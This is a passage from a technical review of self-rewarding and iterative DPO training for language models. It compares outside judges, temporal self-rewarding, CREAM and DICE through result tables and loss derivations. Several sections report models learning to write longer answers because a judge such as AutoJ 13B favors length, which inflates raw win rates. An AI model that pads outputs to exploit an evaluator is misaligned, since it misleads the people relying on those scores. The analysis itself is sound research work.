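| Llama 3 8B | Itself (implicit reward) | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | | |
| Llama 3 8B | InternLM2 and answer keys | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | | |
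| Llama 2 7B | Itself (implicit reward) | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | | |
| Llama 2 7B | InternLM2 and answer keys | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | | |
| Mistral 7B | Itself (prompted) | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 | |
| Mistral 7B | Itself (implicit reward) | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 | |
| Mistral 7B | Skywork | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself (prompted) | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
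| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoJ 6B | 8.73 | 16.28 | 18.15 | 19.64 | 20.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoJ 13B | 8.73 | 14.59 | 19.42 | 21.43 | 19.59 |

### An accurate judge for two rounds

Llama 2 7B benefited most from the outside judge. It lost 9 points in two rounds of judging itself and gained 10 with the outside judge. The model's own labels caused the decline.

Almost all of the gain came in the first round, which added 9.5 points, while the second added 0.5. The model still got about 40 percent of the questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. The judge had the answer keys, which ordinary reward models don't have, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the flattening.

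Llama 3 8B's average score rose 2.9 points in the first round and fell 1.0 in the second. The drop came almost entirely from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 80.8 to 76.0 percent, because changes on the other four tests almost cancelled out. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, so a fall of 4.8 points is about three standard errors and probably not chance. Under self-judging, GSM8K accuracy fell by only 0.5 points in that round.

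Wang and colleagues stopped the Oracle variant after two rounds. Llama 3's steep losses under self-judging came in rounds three to five, so the experiment can't show whether a better judge would have prevented them.

### Steady gains on Mistral

The Skywork run is the best evidence that judge error causes the plateau. With the prompted judge, which was no better than chance on RewardBench, Mistral 7B ended about where it started. With Skywork as the judge, it gained 1.9, 2.0 and 1.8 points in successive rounds, with no sign of saturation. The two runs ended 5.2 points apart, which is about three standard errors.

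However, the model's own implicit reward did nearly as well as Skywork. It added 2.1 and 1.6 points in the last two rounds and ended 1.8 points behind, a gap of about one standard error. So Mistral needed a judge better than guessing, but not necessarily an outside one. Mistral was also a weak model, winning only 16 percent of comparisons at the end, and it may not have reached its plateau in three rounds.

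The MT-Bench scores are less encouraging. With Skywork, they rose from 5.41 to 5.93 in the first round, then slipped to 5.82 and 5.80 because the score for the second turn of the conversations fell from 5.13 to 4.85. The first-turn score held steady. Differences this small on 80 questions could be noise. Zhou and colleagues also point out that Skywork, which was trained on outside preference data rather than the answers Mistral produced during the loop, may judge those answers less well.

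### A judge that rewards length

The longest of these tests ran for four rounds with AutoJ as the judge. With the 6B version, Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.6 points in the first round, against 4.6 when it judged itself. The next three rounds added 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 points, a steadier saturation than in the self-judged run, where gains were uneven. With the 13B version, the model gained more in the second and third rounds but lost 1.8 points in the fourth.

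After four rounds, the three length-controlled win rates were within 1.4 points of each other, less than the standard error of about 2 points. The model reached roughly the same level sooner with the outside judges.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that AutoJ 13B brought "significant improvements" over self-judging, based on the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, neither of which corrects for length. With AutoJ 13B, the raw win rate was 14.3, 22.8, 28.1 and 28.9 percent after successive rounds, while the self-judged model finished at 19.7 percent. Under self-judging, the raw rate stayed below the length-controlled rate. With AutoJ 13B, it started 0.3 points below the length-controlled rate and finished 9.4 points above it, probably because AutoJ 13B favored longer answers and the model learned to write them.

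Some of the improvement may still be real. The final Arena-Hard score was 13.8 with AutoJ 13B and 8.8 with self-judging, a gap much larger than the intervals of about 1.3 points either way. There was no such advantage on MT-Bench, where the final scores were 5.58 and 5.66.

This experiment has a more basic problem as a test of judge error. Wang and colleagues compare the judges only by the models trained on their judgments, and don't measure how often each judge picks the better answer. AutoJ may be no more accurate on these answers than Llama 3.1 8B. If so, we can learn little from the similar final scores about how an accurate judge would affect training.

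### Known correct answers

Pang and colleagues avoid most of this uncertainty by training on questions with known answers. They start from the chat version of Llama 2 70B and, for GSM8K, use only its training set of about 7,500 problems. In each round the model writes 30 solutions to every problem. Each training pair consists of a chosen solution with the right final answer and a rejected solution with a wrong one. They draw ten pairs per problem, leaving 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round after filtering.

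They also add a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer, and the weight $\alpha$ is 1 in their experiments.

They ran the same method on ARC-Challenge and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives percent accuracy from a single answer per question.

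| Test | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | |

The gains are much larger than in self-rewarding experiments, where GSM8K accuracy usually barely moved or fell, but they shrink every round. On GSM8K they were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Approaching 100 percent accuracy doesn't fully explain the decline, because the share of remaining errors removed in each round also fell, from 39 percent to 18, 14 and 3 percent.

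Pang and colleagues suggest that the limit comes from reusing the same prompts in every round. The ARC run supports this, since the number of training pairs fell from 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000 because the model no longer produced wrong answers to many of the questions. On GSM8K, they made sampling more random in the last two rounds, hoping for more wrong solutions to learn from.

On MATH, the model's gains shrank from 5.2 to 2.2 to 0.9 points over three rounds. Running out of wrong answers can't explain this, because the model still failed about four in five test problems after the third round, and every round had around 75,000 pairs. Reusing the prompts could still matter if the model had already learned most of what it could from those problems.

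The model can also do better than its score at the plateau. When Pang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and took the most common final answer, GSM8K accuracy after the fourth round was 88.7 percent, 7 points above the single-answer score. The model could therefore still find many right answers that it didn't give reliably, but another round of training on correct labels added almost nothing.

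New answers from the improved model improved accuracy more than extra pairs from the old one. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy from 73.1 to 74.8 percent, while a second round reached 78.0 percent.

### Correct labels with the ordinary DPO loss

Even with correct labels, DPO did worse without the extra loss term. On the same first-round GSM8K pairs, ordinary DPO reached 61.8 percent, compared with 73.1 percent with the term. When Pang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the chosen solutions, it scored 65.2 percent, and ordinary DPO then lowered it to 60.3. On MATH, the score fell from 16.8 percent after fine-tuning to 10.5 percent after DPO.

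The log-probability of the chosen GSM8K solutions fell during ordinary DPO training and rose with the extra term. This fall is the likelihood displacement described earlier, and here it occurred alongside lower accuracy on problems with one right answer. It may also explain why Llama 3's GSM8K score fell in the *CREAM* Oracle run, which used ordinary DPO, but this is a conjecture because Wang and colleagues don't report log-probabilities for that run.

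A loop can therefore lose accuracy even with good labels, and an outside judge can't fix a problem in the loss. This makes the results of Pang and colleagues harder to compare with self-rewarding training. Some of their large gains come from the loss and some from the labels, and they did not run their loss with self-generated labels to separate the two.

### Errors in answer checking

Checking final answers can also accept bad solutions, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts review solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28 percent of these solutions to be false positives for problems that took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and 49 percent for problems that took five to eight.

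Sampling more solutions therefore produces more pairs but also more bad labels. When Rao and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 2 to 16, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got three times as many training pairs, but its average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7. The drop is two to three times the reported variation between runs, so the extra pairs didn't help and probably did some harm.

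This matters most for MATH, where Pang and colleagues' model rarely found a right answer. Wrong labels could explain some of its plateau there, even though the answers were known. It matters less for the later rounds on GSM8K, when most of the model's solutions were correct.

### How much of the plateau remains

These experiments include eight runs with an outside judge or known answers. In seven of them, the last round improved the score by less than a fifth as much as the first, and in two of those seven the score fell. The exception is Mistral 7B with Skywork, whose last gain was 95 percent of its first. The runs differ in length and benchmark, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that judge error isn't the only cause of saturation.

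An outside judge changes the level at which the loop flattens, and the change is larger when the model's own judge is worse. At the last round that both versions reached, the version with the outside judge scored 19.3 points higher on Llama 2 and 5.2 higher on Mistral with the prompted judge, but only 1.8 higher on Mistral with the implicit reward and 1.4 on Llama 3. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was +1.0 for AutoJ 6B and −0.3 for AutoJ 13B, both well within the error.

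A better judge seems to help more against decline than against flattening. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a similar contrast outside self-rewarding training. DPO improved models when the feedback was reliable, but with unreliable feedback it either overfitted to the errors or, under strong regularization, changed the model too little to help.

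The remaining flattening fits the earlier calculation for answers of nearly equal quality, in which even a perfect judge recovered only part of the lost signal. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) provides some evidence that a model's solutions become less diverse as its accuracy improves, based on five rounds of combined supervised and DPO training on Llama 2 70B with GSM8K.

There seems to be no published test of the plain loop with a strong outside judge over more than four rounds. The closest long run is on a different task, describing a language model's internal activations in words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran DPO for up to six rounds and found large gains in the first few and smaller ones afterward. Training stopped early once validation gains became small, so the run doesn't show whether further rounds would have led to a decline.

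## Experiments that take chosen and rejected answers from different model versions

A better judge can rank the current model's answers more accurately, but it can't make them differ more in quality. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, Wang and colleagues try to keep a quality gap by taking rejected answers from the model as it was before the loop and chosen answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead of the current one. After the same number of training runs, their method finished 5 to 12 points ahead of plain self-rewarding on three of five models. It is less clear whether the method removes saturation, because they ran it for only two rounds, and a simpler version had almost stopped gaining on AlpacaEval by the last of its four rounds.

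### One prompt through a temporal round

Take the stain-removal question in the second round, when the current model has already moved away from the initial one. Each of the two models writes seven answers, and the current model grades all fourteen with the five-point rubric. A temporary model later writes seven more. Suppose the scores are these:

| Answers from | Scores |
|---|---|
| Current model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 |
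| Initial model | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Temporary "future" model | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 |

The plain loop would pair an answer scored 4 with one scored 3. Wang and colleagues keep the 4 as the chosen answer but reject the lowest-scored of all fourteen answers, which here is the initial model's answer scored 2. They call this anchored rejection. If the two models' lowest scores had tied, they would have used the current model's answer as the rejected one.

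Training a copy of the current model with DPO on these pairs produces the future model. The current model grades the future model's seven answers, and the best one, which scores 5, replaces the chosen answer that scored 4. The rejected answer stays the same, so the score gap is now three points instead of one. The future model is then discarded, and training starts again from the current model's weights on the improved pairs to produce the model for the next round.

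An answer from the future model replaces the chosen answer only if its score is strictly higher. The rubric's maximum score is 5, so a chosen answer that already has a 5 can't be replaced. This step should therefore affect fewer prompts as the model gets better.

### Results on five models

Each temporal round includes two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compare two temporal rounds with four plain ones. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, after two and four training runs.

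| Model | Before the loop | Plain, 2 runs | Temporal, 2 runs | Plain, 4 runs | Temporal, 4 runs | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 4.79 | 3.37 | 3.41 | +0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 17.00 | 20.48 | 19.92 | 27.94 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 33.51 | 30.33 | 35.57 | 38.70 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 21.66 | 27.85 | 21.53 | 34.01 | +12.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 18.97 | 32.11 | 25.48 | 30.58 | +5.1 |

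The standard error of the final difference is a little over 2 points for every model except the smallest. The differences for Qwen and the 8B Llama are far larger than their standard errors, and Mistral's is about twice its standard error. The 70B model's advantage is 1.3 standard errors, and it nearly disappears on the other measures, with 40.1 against 38.9 on Arena-Hard and 33.7 against 32.9 in raw win rate. After two training runs, the 70B model was behind the plain loop.

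This pattern fits the idea that the method fixes saturation. Qwen, the only model that clearly stopped improving under plain self-rewarding, gained the most. The 70B model gained less, and it may still have been improving under plain self-rewarding. With only five models, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

The comparison matches the number of training runs but not the number of answers generated and graded. Two temporal rounds use 42 answers per prompt, 21 in each round, while four plain rounds use 28.

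Wang and colleagues also report that the 8B model did better outside the training domain than it had after the last plain round. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 56.3 percent on GSM8K and from 51.8 to 54.4 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model solved 43 of 164 HumanEval problems, up from 39. They call the GSM8K gain significant, but 1.3 points is about 17 questions and less than one standard error. Scores rose on all the tests, which is modest evidence of a small but real improvement.

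### Separating the old answers from the future answers

To find out which half of the method matters, Wang and colleagues removed the future model and kept the old rejected answers. This version trains once per round, so they could run it for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Old rejected answers only | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |
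| Full method | | 20.48 | | 27.94 |

With four runs each, the old rejected answers account for 5.8 of the 8.0 points that separate the full method from the plain loop. The future model adds the other 2.2, which is about one standard error, and after two runs it adds nothing.

That last comparison depends on which figure is right for the full method's first round. The main results and both detailed appendix tables give 20.48, but the ablation table gives 24.08. The 24.08 is probably a typing error, because it is 20.48 with two digits swapped and the raw win rate is 19.07 everywhere.

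The first round also helps separate the effect of using old answers from that of extra sampling, because the current and initial models are still the same. In that round, anchored rejection only picks the rejected answer from fourteen samples instead of seven, which widens the expected quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers by 13 percent if quality is normally distributed. The win rate was just 1.1 points higher than the plain loop's. The advantage became large in the next two rounds, as the model moved away from its starting point, so extra sampling probably explains little of it.

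The version with only old answers still saturated on AlpacaEval, where it gained 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points over the four rounds. Its Arena-Hard score rose each round by uneven amounts, from 8.1 to 13.4 overall. Old rejected answers kept the gains large for about one more round than in the plain loop. The full method has no third round, but its second round gained less than its first on all five models, and the length-controlled win rate fell on two of them.

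Later work applies the idea of learning from a slightly more advanced model to training with checkable answers. *Near-Future Policy Optimization*, the method in *Learning from the Near Future* (2026), continues training a model for a number of steps, freezes the result, and saves the answers that a checker verifies as correct. The earlier checkpoint then trains on those answers along with its own. The method drops prompts that the later model never answers correctly. Using a checker removes a weakness of the temporal method, in which the current model judges the future model's answers even though the future model has just trained on that judge's preferences. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of Wang and colleagues' paper adds that the temporal strategy helps in online reinforcement learning on mathematics, but gives no figures.

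### What a model learns from its older self

The linear softmax model from the mathematics of DPO helps explain why old rejected answers are effective. In that model, an answer's gradient is its features minus the current model's average features. Suppose the judge picks at random, the chosen answer comes from the current model and the rejected one from the old model. The chosen gradients then average zero, and the average update is

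$$\text{update}\;\propto\;\bar\varphi_{\text{current}}-\bar\varphi_{\text{old}}$$

where each $\bar\varphi$ is a model's average feature vector. In the plain loop, a random judge teaches the model nothing. Here the model continues in whatever direction the earlier rounds took it, even if the judge is useless. The origin of the answers works as a second label.

Wang and colleagues state that their method stops working if plain self-rewarding fails to improve the model at all. If the model hasn't changed, the two averages are equal and the update is zero. The plain loop never improved Llama 3.2 3B, and the temporal method didn't raise its length-controlled win rate either.

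The second label is reliable only if the earlier changes were improvements. If the model's answers became longer as well as better, training with the old model's answers as the rejected ones makes them longer still. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how far DPO can push such a feature. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Preferring two over three lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

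The temporal results show signs of the same length effect. Mistral's raw win rate rose from 32.1 to 35.2 percent in the second round, while its length-controlled rate fell from 32.1 to 30.6. The 3B Llama and both runs with the outside judge AutoJ followed the same pattern. The change was largest with AutoJ 13B, which had already seemed to favor long answers in the plain loop. In one round, the raw rate rose from 31.3 to 35.4 percent and the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6 to 19.9, about level with the plain loop's final 19.6 under the same judge.

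Geng and colleagues prove when a comparison between two weak models improves a third. Their student is a linear classifier that trains to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker teacher. Each model is a direction of length one, and $\alpha$ is its cosine with the true direction, so $\alpha=1$ means perfect accuracy. The vector $e$ is the part of a model's direction that is perpendicular to the truth, which represents its errors. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves if

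$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)>0$$

The subscripts $0$, $c$ and $r$ stand for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. The first term is the useful signal from the difference in the teachers' accuracy. The other term measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. When there are many dimensions, the errors of unrelated models hardly overlap, so this term is usually small.

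That reassurance doesn't hold for self-rewarding training, because the student and the teachers are versions of the same model. If the current model is both the student and the stronger teacher, the condition becomes

$$\kappa=\alpha_0\,(e_0\cdot e_r)-\alpha_r(1-\alpha_0^2)>0$$

Suppose the current model's direction has a correct part of 0.8 and a faulty part of 0.6, and the fault is padding. The old model has a correct part of 0.6 and a faulty part of 0.8. If the old model's fault is also padding, $\kappa$ is +0.17 and the current model improves. If the old model's fault is vagueness, $\kappa$ is −0.22 and the current model gets worse, even though it classifies 80 percent of cases correctly and the old model only 70 percent. Moving away from the old model then removes some of what the old model had right without reducing the padding.

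Comparing the model's answers with those of an older version therefore helps when the loop has reduced a fault, but it can hurt when the loop has replaced one fault with another. The calculation omits the judge's selection among the answers, which gives the real method another signal.

The proof also suggests that a wide gap between the teachers can't fully prevent diminishing returns. The useful signal contains the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$, which shrinks as the student improves. When the student's accuracy rises from 67 to 86 percent, the same gap yields a quarter as much signal.

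### Gap size and absolute quality

Geng and colleagues tested whether the chosen answer in a pair must be good or only much better than the rejected one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Tülu's standard recipe takes answers from many strong models and has GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the chosen ones and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones, with no judge. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard recipe.

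They then trained the same model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then stayed level.

The absolute quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but less than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11.4 points below Tülu on the benchmarks, still improved Tülu by 2.1 points, though this was less than expected from the size of that gap. Chosen answers about as good as Tülu's own were enough for nearly the full gain.

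Tülu got worse with two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of answers much better than Tülu's own removes good behavior, an instance of likelihood displacement.

These results support the design of the temporal method. A self-rewarding model's chosen answers are always about as good as the model itself. These experiments suggest that this is good enough, so the gap between chosen and rejected answers is the more likely constraint. But the plateau at 0.55 means that making the rejected answers worse eventually stops helping. Because the initial model stays fixed while the current model improves, the gap can keep growing past that point.

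Geng and colleagues' closest test to anchored rejection gave a much smaller gain than the temporal method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, again with no judge. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. Preferring the larger model's answers helped, but only by 0.4 points for a model that Meta had already trained on preferences. Much of the temporal method's larger gain probably comes from the judge's selection, or from starting with models that had no preference training.

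Taking chosen and rejected answers from separate sources isn't sufficient either. SPIN takes its chosen answers from a fixed dataset, but as a baseline in *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 8.73 to 8.93 percent in four rounds, perhaps because the dataset answers were hardly better than the model's own.

### Choosing rare answers

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers does not restore variety to the current model's answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of variety by changing which answers from a single model form the pair. An outside reward model scores the sampled answers. Answers within a set distance of the top score count as good, and the rarest of these becomes the chosen answer. Answers within the same distance of the bottom score count as bad, and the most typical becomes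 the rejected answer. Rarity can mean low probability under the model or unusual words. The training loss is ordinary DPO.

Meta-Rewarding uses the same kind of threshold to favor short answers. Both methods accept a smaller score gap to control another property, while the temporal method gives up some control over such properties to get a larger gap.

Their experiments also measure, under controlled conditions, how DPO reduces variety. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random character with a first name, a city and an occupation. A rule gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was in the right format and 0 otherwise, so judge errors could not affect the results. The table gives the number of distinct values as a share of the correctly formatted answers, averaged over the three attributes.

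| Training | Distinct values (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| DPO on pairs sampled once | 20.4 | 99.3 |
| DPO on fresh pairs from the current model | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| Diverse pairs, sampled once, by word frequency | 45.0 | 98.7 |
| Diverse pairs, fresh from the current model, by word frequency | 54.1 | 99.8 |

The first two rows aren't quite comparable because the untrained model had fewer than half as many valid answers, and the share of distinct values falls as the number of valid answers grows. In the two DPO rows, which are comparable, continually sampling pairs from the model in training left fewer than half as many distinct values as sampling them once. This supports the claim that repeated training on a model's own answers narrows them, though a self-rewarding loop resamples only once per round.

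On story writing, the gain in variety came with some loss of quality. Lanchantin and colleagues had models list five keywords for a story title. With the threshold at 30 percent of the score range, their method produced 74.6 percent more variety than DPO, but the reward model's score was 6.4 percent lower. For full stories, a threshold of 10 percent kept the score close to DPO's. The stories had 737 distinct words per title, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the untrained model, so the method still lost about half as many distinct words as DPO did.

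The experiments used a single stage of training, on creative tasks where variety is a goal in itself. Rare answers could give a self-rewarding loop more to choose from in the next round, but a weak judge might also take rare errors for good answers. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

### Old pairs and the mistakes of the current model

A rejected answer from an earlier model version may be too easy to distinguish from the chosen one. The model could lower its loss by moving further from mistakes it no longer makes, while its present mistakes never appear as rejected answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an argument for this concern in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Suppose the model gives a bad answer probability $p$, and that answer never occurs as a rejected one. The best answer can then have probability at most $1-p$, however many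 rounds follow. The DPO loss can still go to zero, because lowering the probability of the rejected answers in the data is enough. Sampling from the current model removes the problem, since a high-probability answer soon appears among the samples.

Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback (a public collection of preference pairs), collapsed after two more rounds on the same kind of pairs. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7 to 13.4 percent after the first round, then fell to 5.0 after the second. A Llama 3 8B model with the same history didn't collapse, and its win rate rose from 18.2 to 21.0 percent.

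Anchored rejection is less exposed to this problem because the chosen answers are fresh, and the current model's worst answer becomes the rejected one whenever it scores as low as the old model's worst. Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happens, which would show how much the training still addresses current mistakes. Cai and colleagues' coding experiments suggest that taking rejected answers from the student's original model helps only modestly.

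Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, mixes the two kinds of data. In each round the current model writes 16 answers per prompt, and the implicit reward picks the best and the worst. Some of the training pairs still come from UltraFeedback, half of them for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama, which is meant to stop the model from forgetting what it learned there. DICE also subtracts a penalty for length from the implicit reward:

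$$r_{\text{DICE}}(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-a\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters, and $a$ is set so that chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average. Without the penalty, the chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer, and with it they were 21 characters shorter. The penalty removes a length difference that is easy to learn but carries little information about quality.

The penalty improved win rates more than the old pairs did. In Zephyr's first round, with no old pairs, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3 to 18.9 percent. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4 percent. Adding old pairs raised the best result over two rounds from 18.9 to 20.7 percent for Zephyr and from 26.9 to 27.6 percent for Llama. Both gains were smaller than one standard error. Chen and colleagues chose the share of old pairs by its AlpacaEval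 score, but the same share also scored best on Arena-Hard.

The improvement did not last. These are the length-controlled win rates over three rounds, with a prompted judge for comparison:

| Model and method | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, prompted judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
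| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |

Both DICE models lost about 7 points in the third round, more than three standard errors, even with old pairs included and length controlled. The raw win rates also fell, so longer answers can't be the cause. Both models had seemed to improve steadily over the first two rounds, and Wang and colleagues ran the temporal method for only two. Chen and colleagues suspect the prompts caused the drop, because DICE used the same set in every round, whereas the temporal method used a new set each time.

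## Experiments that reward or filter by judge consistency

A self-rewarding model can check its judgments without outside help by comparing them with those of an earlier version of itself or of its other built-in judge. CREAM and SCIR use such comparisons to decide how much to rely on each label. CREAM prevented the steep decline in Llama 3's performance, but the gains ended after three rounds. SCIR, the method of Zhou and colleagues, more than doubled the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B in three rounds but stalled on the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct. Agreement is limited evidence that a label is correct, because two judges from one model can make the same mistakes.

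### The consistency rate on one prompt

Wang and colleagues build CREAM's training loss on the consistency rate between the current model's ranking and its predecessor's. Suppose the current model ranks five stain-removal answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the previous model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The rankings differ on which of answers 1 and 2 is better and on which of answers 4 and 5 is better. They agree on the other eight of the ten pairs, so

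$$\tau=\frac{8-2}{10}=0.6,\qquad C=\frac{0.6+1}{2}=0.8$$

The average over all prompts gives a single rate $C$ for the round. The training pair is the same as in the plain loop, with answer 1 chosen and answer 5 rejected. Only the loss changes, to a mixture of ordinary DPO and DPO with the two labels swapped:

$$L=C\,L_{\text{DPO}}+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO, swapped}}$$

### The mixture as label smoothing

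Let $\Delta$ again be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of $\Delta$, and $\sigma(-\Delta)=1-\sigma(\Delta)$, so the loss on one pair is

$$\ell(\Delta)=-C\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-C)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no question, except that the target is $C$ instead of 1. Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing. Its derivative gives the strength of the push toward the chosen answer:

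$$-\frac{d\ell}{d\Delta}=C-\sigma(\Delta)$$

In plain DPO this factor is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the difference between the two answers. In CREAM with $C=0.8$, the factor reaches zero at $\Delta=1.39$, where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.8$, and beyond that point training narrows the difference. CREAM therefore limits how strongly the model can prefer one answer over the other.

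At the start of a round, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.5, so the push toward the chosen answer is $2C-1$ times as strong as in plain DPO. It is zero at $C=0.5$ and reverses toward the rejected answer when $C$ is lower.

### Five rounds on Llama 3

The table shows the average consistency rate of the training data in each round, the initial push that follows from it, and the average accuracy on the five *CREAM* tests.

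| Round | Consistency rate | Initial push, plain DPO = 1 | Accuracy with CREAM (%) | Accuracy with the plain loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | | | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 81.72 | 80.99 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 83.37 | 80.71 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 83.65 | 79.32 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 83.08 | 75.55 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 82.73 | 68.59 |

With CREAM, accuracy peaked in the third round instead of the first. It then fell by 0.9 points over two rounds, about one standard error, whereas the plain loop lost 12.4 points after its peak. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 82.5 percent with CREAM but fell to 59.3 percent in the plain loop.

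With CREAM, performance leveled off instead of declining. The gains still shrank, from 1.5 and 1.7 points in the first two rounds to 0.3 in the third, and then turned slightly negative.

It also made the judge much more stable. After two rounds, the current and previous judges picked the same best and worst answers for 59 percent of prompts, compared with 12 percent in the plain loop.

### A first round that favors the rejected answer

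In the formula, the first round's consistency rate of 0.39 gives the swapped labels 61 percent of the weight. Training therefore pushes toward the rejected answer until $\Delta$ reaches −0.45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one would by then be almost 90 times what it was at the start of the round. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe 0.39 as acceptable and say that it won't make training rely heavily on reversed preferences.

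Accuracy nevertheless rose by 1.5 points in that round. Part of the rise could be chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors. The first-round ranking favors answers that supervised fine-tuning made more likely, whether or not they are better, so it may have been so unreliable that reversing it did little harm.

The low value comes from an approximation. Wang and colleagues derive the mixture by adding a penalty on confident preferences to the DPO loss. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the weight on the original labels is

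$$C_\lambda=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

This weight is never below 0.5 for a positive penalty. They then replace it with $1-\lambda$, which is close when $\lambda$ is small, and estimate $\lambda$ as the share of answer pairs that the two models order differently. In the first round that share was 0.61, so the exact formula would give a weight of 0.73, but the approximation gives 0.39. In the second round the two formulas give 0.93 and 0.92. The approximation is therefore inaccurate only when the judges often disagree, which is when the correction matters most. Wang and colleagues report no run with the exact formula.

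The jump to 0.92 is also ambiguous. If the first round changed the model only a little, its rankings would resemble its predecessor's whether or not they were correct.

### Which parts of CREAM matter

Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with simpler ways of making the loop more cautious. These are average accuracies on Llama 3, in percent:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 |
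| DPO loss multiplied by 0.25 | 81.29 | 81.32 |
| DPO with a penalty on the difference between the answers' probability ratios | 81.03 | 81.81 |
| Three judges, average reward | 81.49 | 81.34 |
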